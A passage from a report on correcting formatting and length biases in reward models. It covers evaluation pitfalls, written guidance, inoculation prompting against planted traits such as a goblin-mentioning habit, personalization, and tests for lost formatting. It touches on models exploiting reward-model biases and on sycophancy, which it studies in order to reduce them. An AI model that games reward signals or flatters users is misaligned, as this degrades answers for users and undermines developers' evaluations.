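Tests of the reward model alone can't reveal these side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To prove this, they construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test results but different starting models, and tuning produces a different outcome in each. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported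 enough evidence to rule out substitution.

Averages over a whole test set can also hide biases on individual kinds of prompt. One published correction for length reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the prompts of AlpacaEval. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. On math problems, all five favored longer answers.

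Developers should therefore use the corrected reward model to select or train answers before deciding whether the correction worked. Best-of-n sampling takes the least compute, but a short tuning run is more realistic. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. For a formatting correction, developers should also report changes in every other formatting feature, since the model may replace bold labels with headings. They should also report the spread of the reward model's scores, because a wider spread makes tuning stronger.

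### Written guidance and personal settings

Unlike a single penalty, written guidance can specify when formatting is appropriate. A rule might call for numbered steps in a procedure, paragraphs in a condolence letter and no markup in text the user will paste into an email. Developers can give such rules to the people who label pairs, to an LLM judge or to the tuned model.

Rules for raters cost little if the developer is already collecting new labels, but they don't change existing labels. They can also fail if raters don't notice how much a layout affects them. The later fall in emoji use at Meta may not have come from its new annotation guidelines, because the company also changed its data mix. Rules for the tuned model, such as OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, take effect immediately and need no training. But they don't remove the habit, which can return wherever the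 instruction is missing or the model doesn't follow it.

A developer can also use *inoculation prompting*, which adds a request for the unwanted feature, such as "use plenty of bold text", to every training prompt and removes it after training. The request explains the bold text in the chosen responses, so the model is less likely to learn to use bold text without being asked. In tests by Bhalla and colleagues, this method substantially reduced traits they had planted, including one that led a model to mention goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. It was less consistent than token filtering or reward shaping at reducing the formatting that models learn from DPO on Dolci.

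No single formatting rule will suit every reader, since some prefer paragraphs to lists. A developer could instead learn a formatting weight for each reader, as Movva and colleagues did for annotators. BA-DPO's estimates of each annotator's bias could serve the same purpose. In the experiment with planted biases, these estimates correlated with the true biases at 0.95 or higher and predicted each annotator's later votes about as well as the true biases did.

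Neither approach personalizes answers by itself, because the tuned model has no information about who is reading. A developer could add the user's own weight to the score when choosing among several answers, but generating several answers for each reply takes more computation. A simpler option is to let users choose between paragraphs and lists in their settings and pass that choice to the model as an instruction. This also avoids inferring preferences from past conversations. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating estimates of an individual's biases as personal data.

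### Checking for lost formatting

The most serious objection to these corrections is that readers often want the formatting. A target of 50% in matched pairs makes sense only if bold text and lists are worthless, and counterfactual pairs train a reward model to treat them as signs of a worse answer. If people voted for lists because lists helped them, the corrected model will be harder to use, and a test of factual accuracy won't show it.

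The overall rate of formatting doesn't show whether a correction removed formatting from the right places. Suppose a model uses lists in 80% of how-to answers and 40% of personal letters, and a correction lowers the average of the two rates from 60% to 40%. If the new rates are 78% and 2%, the correction has removed lists mainly where they were out of place. If they are 60% and 20%, it has removed lists from many how-to answers where they could have helped and left them in a fifth of letters.

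To find out which has happened, a developer can tune two models from the same checkpoint, one with the correction and one without, and compare their answers to three kinds of request:

- *Requests that specify a format*, such as a table with three columns or plain text without bullets. A program can check whether each model complied. A fall in compliance means the correction has made the model worse at following instructions.
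- *Requests where structure plausibly helps*, such as procedures and comparisons of several products. Readers should use the answers to complete a task, while the developer records their speed and mistakes. If they do worse with the corrected model's answers, the correction may have removed something useful. To confirm that formatting is the cause, the developer can restore it without changing the words and repeat the test.
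- *Requests where structure is usually out of place*, such as letters, stories and casual conversation. Formatting should fall here, and people comparing the two models' answers should like the new ones at least as much.

The developer should also compare the corrected reward model with human judgments on matched pairs, separately for each kind of request. Detecting a rise in miscalibration like the one for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, takes about 900 pairs per version if the two versions score separate sets of pairs, and fewer if both score the same pairs. If the corrected model now prefers lists for procedures less often than people do, the developer can weaken the correction or replace some of the ties and counterfactual pairs with human-labeled pairs.
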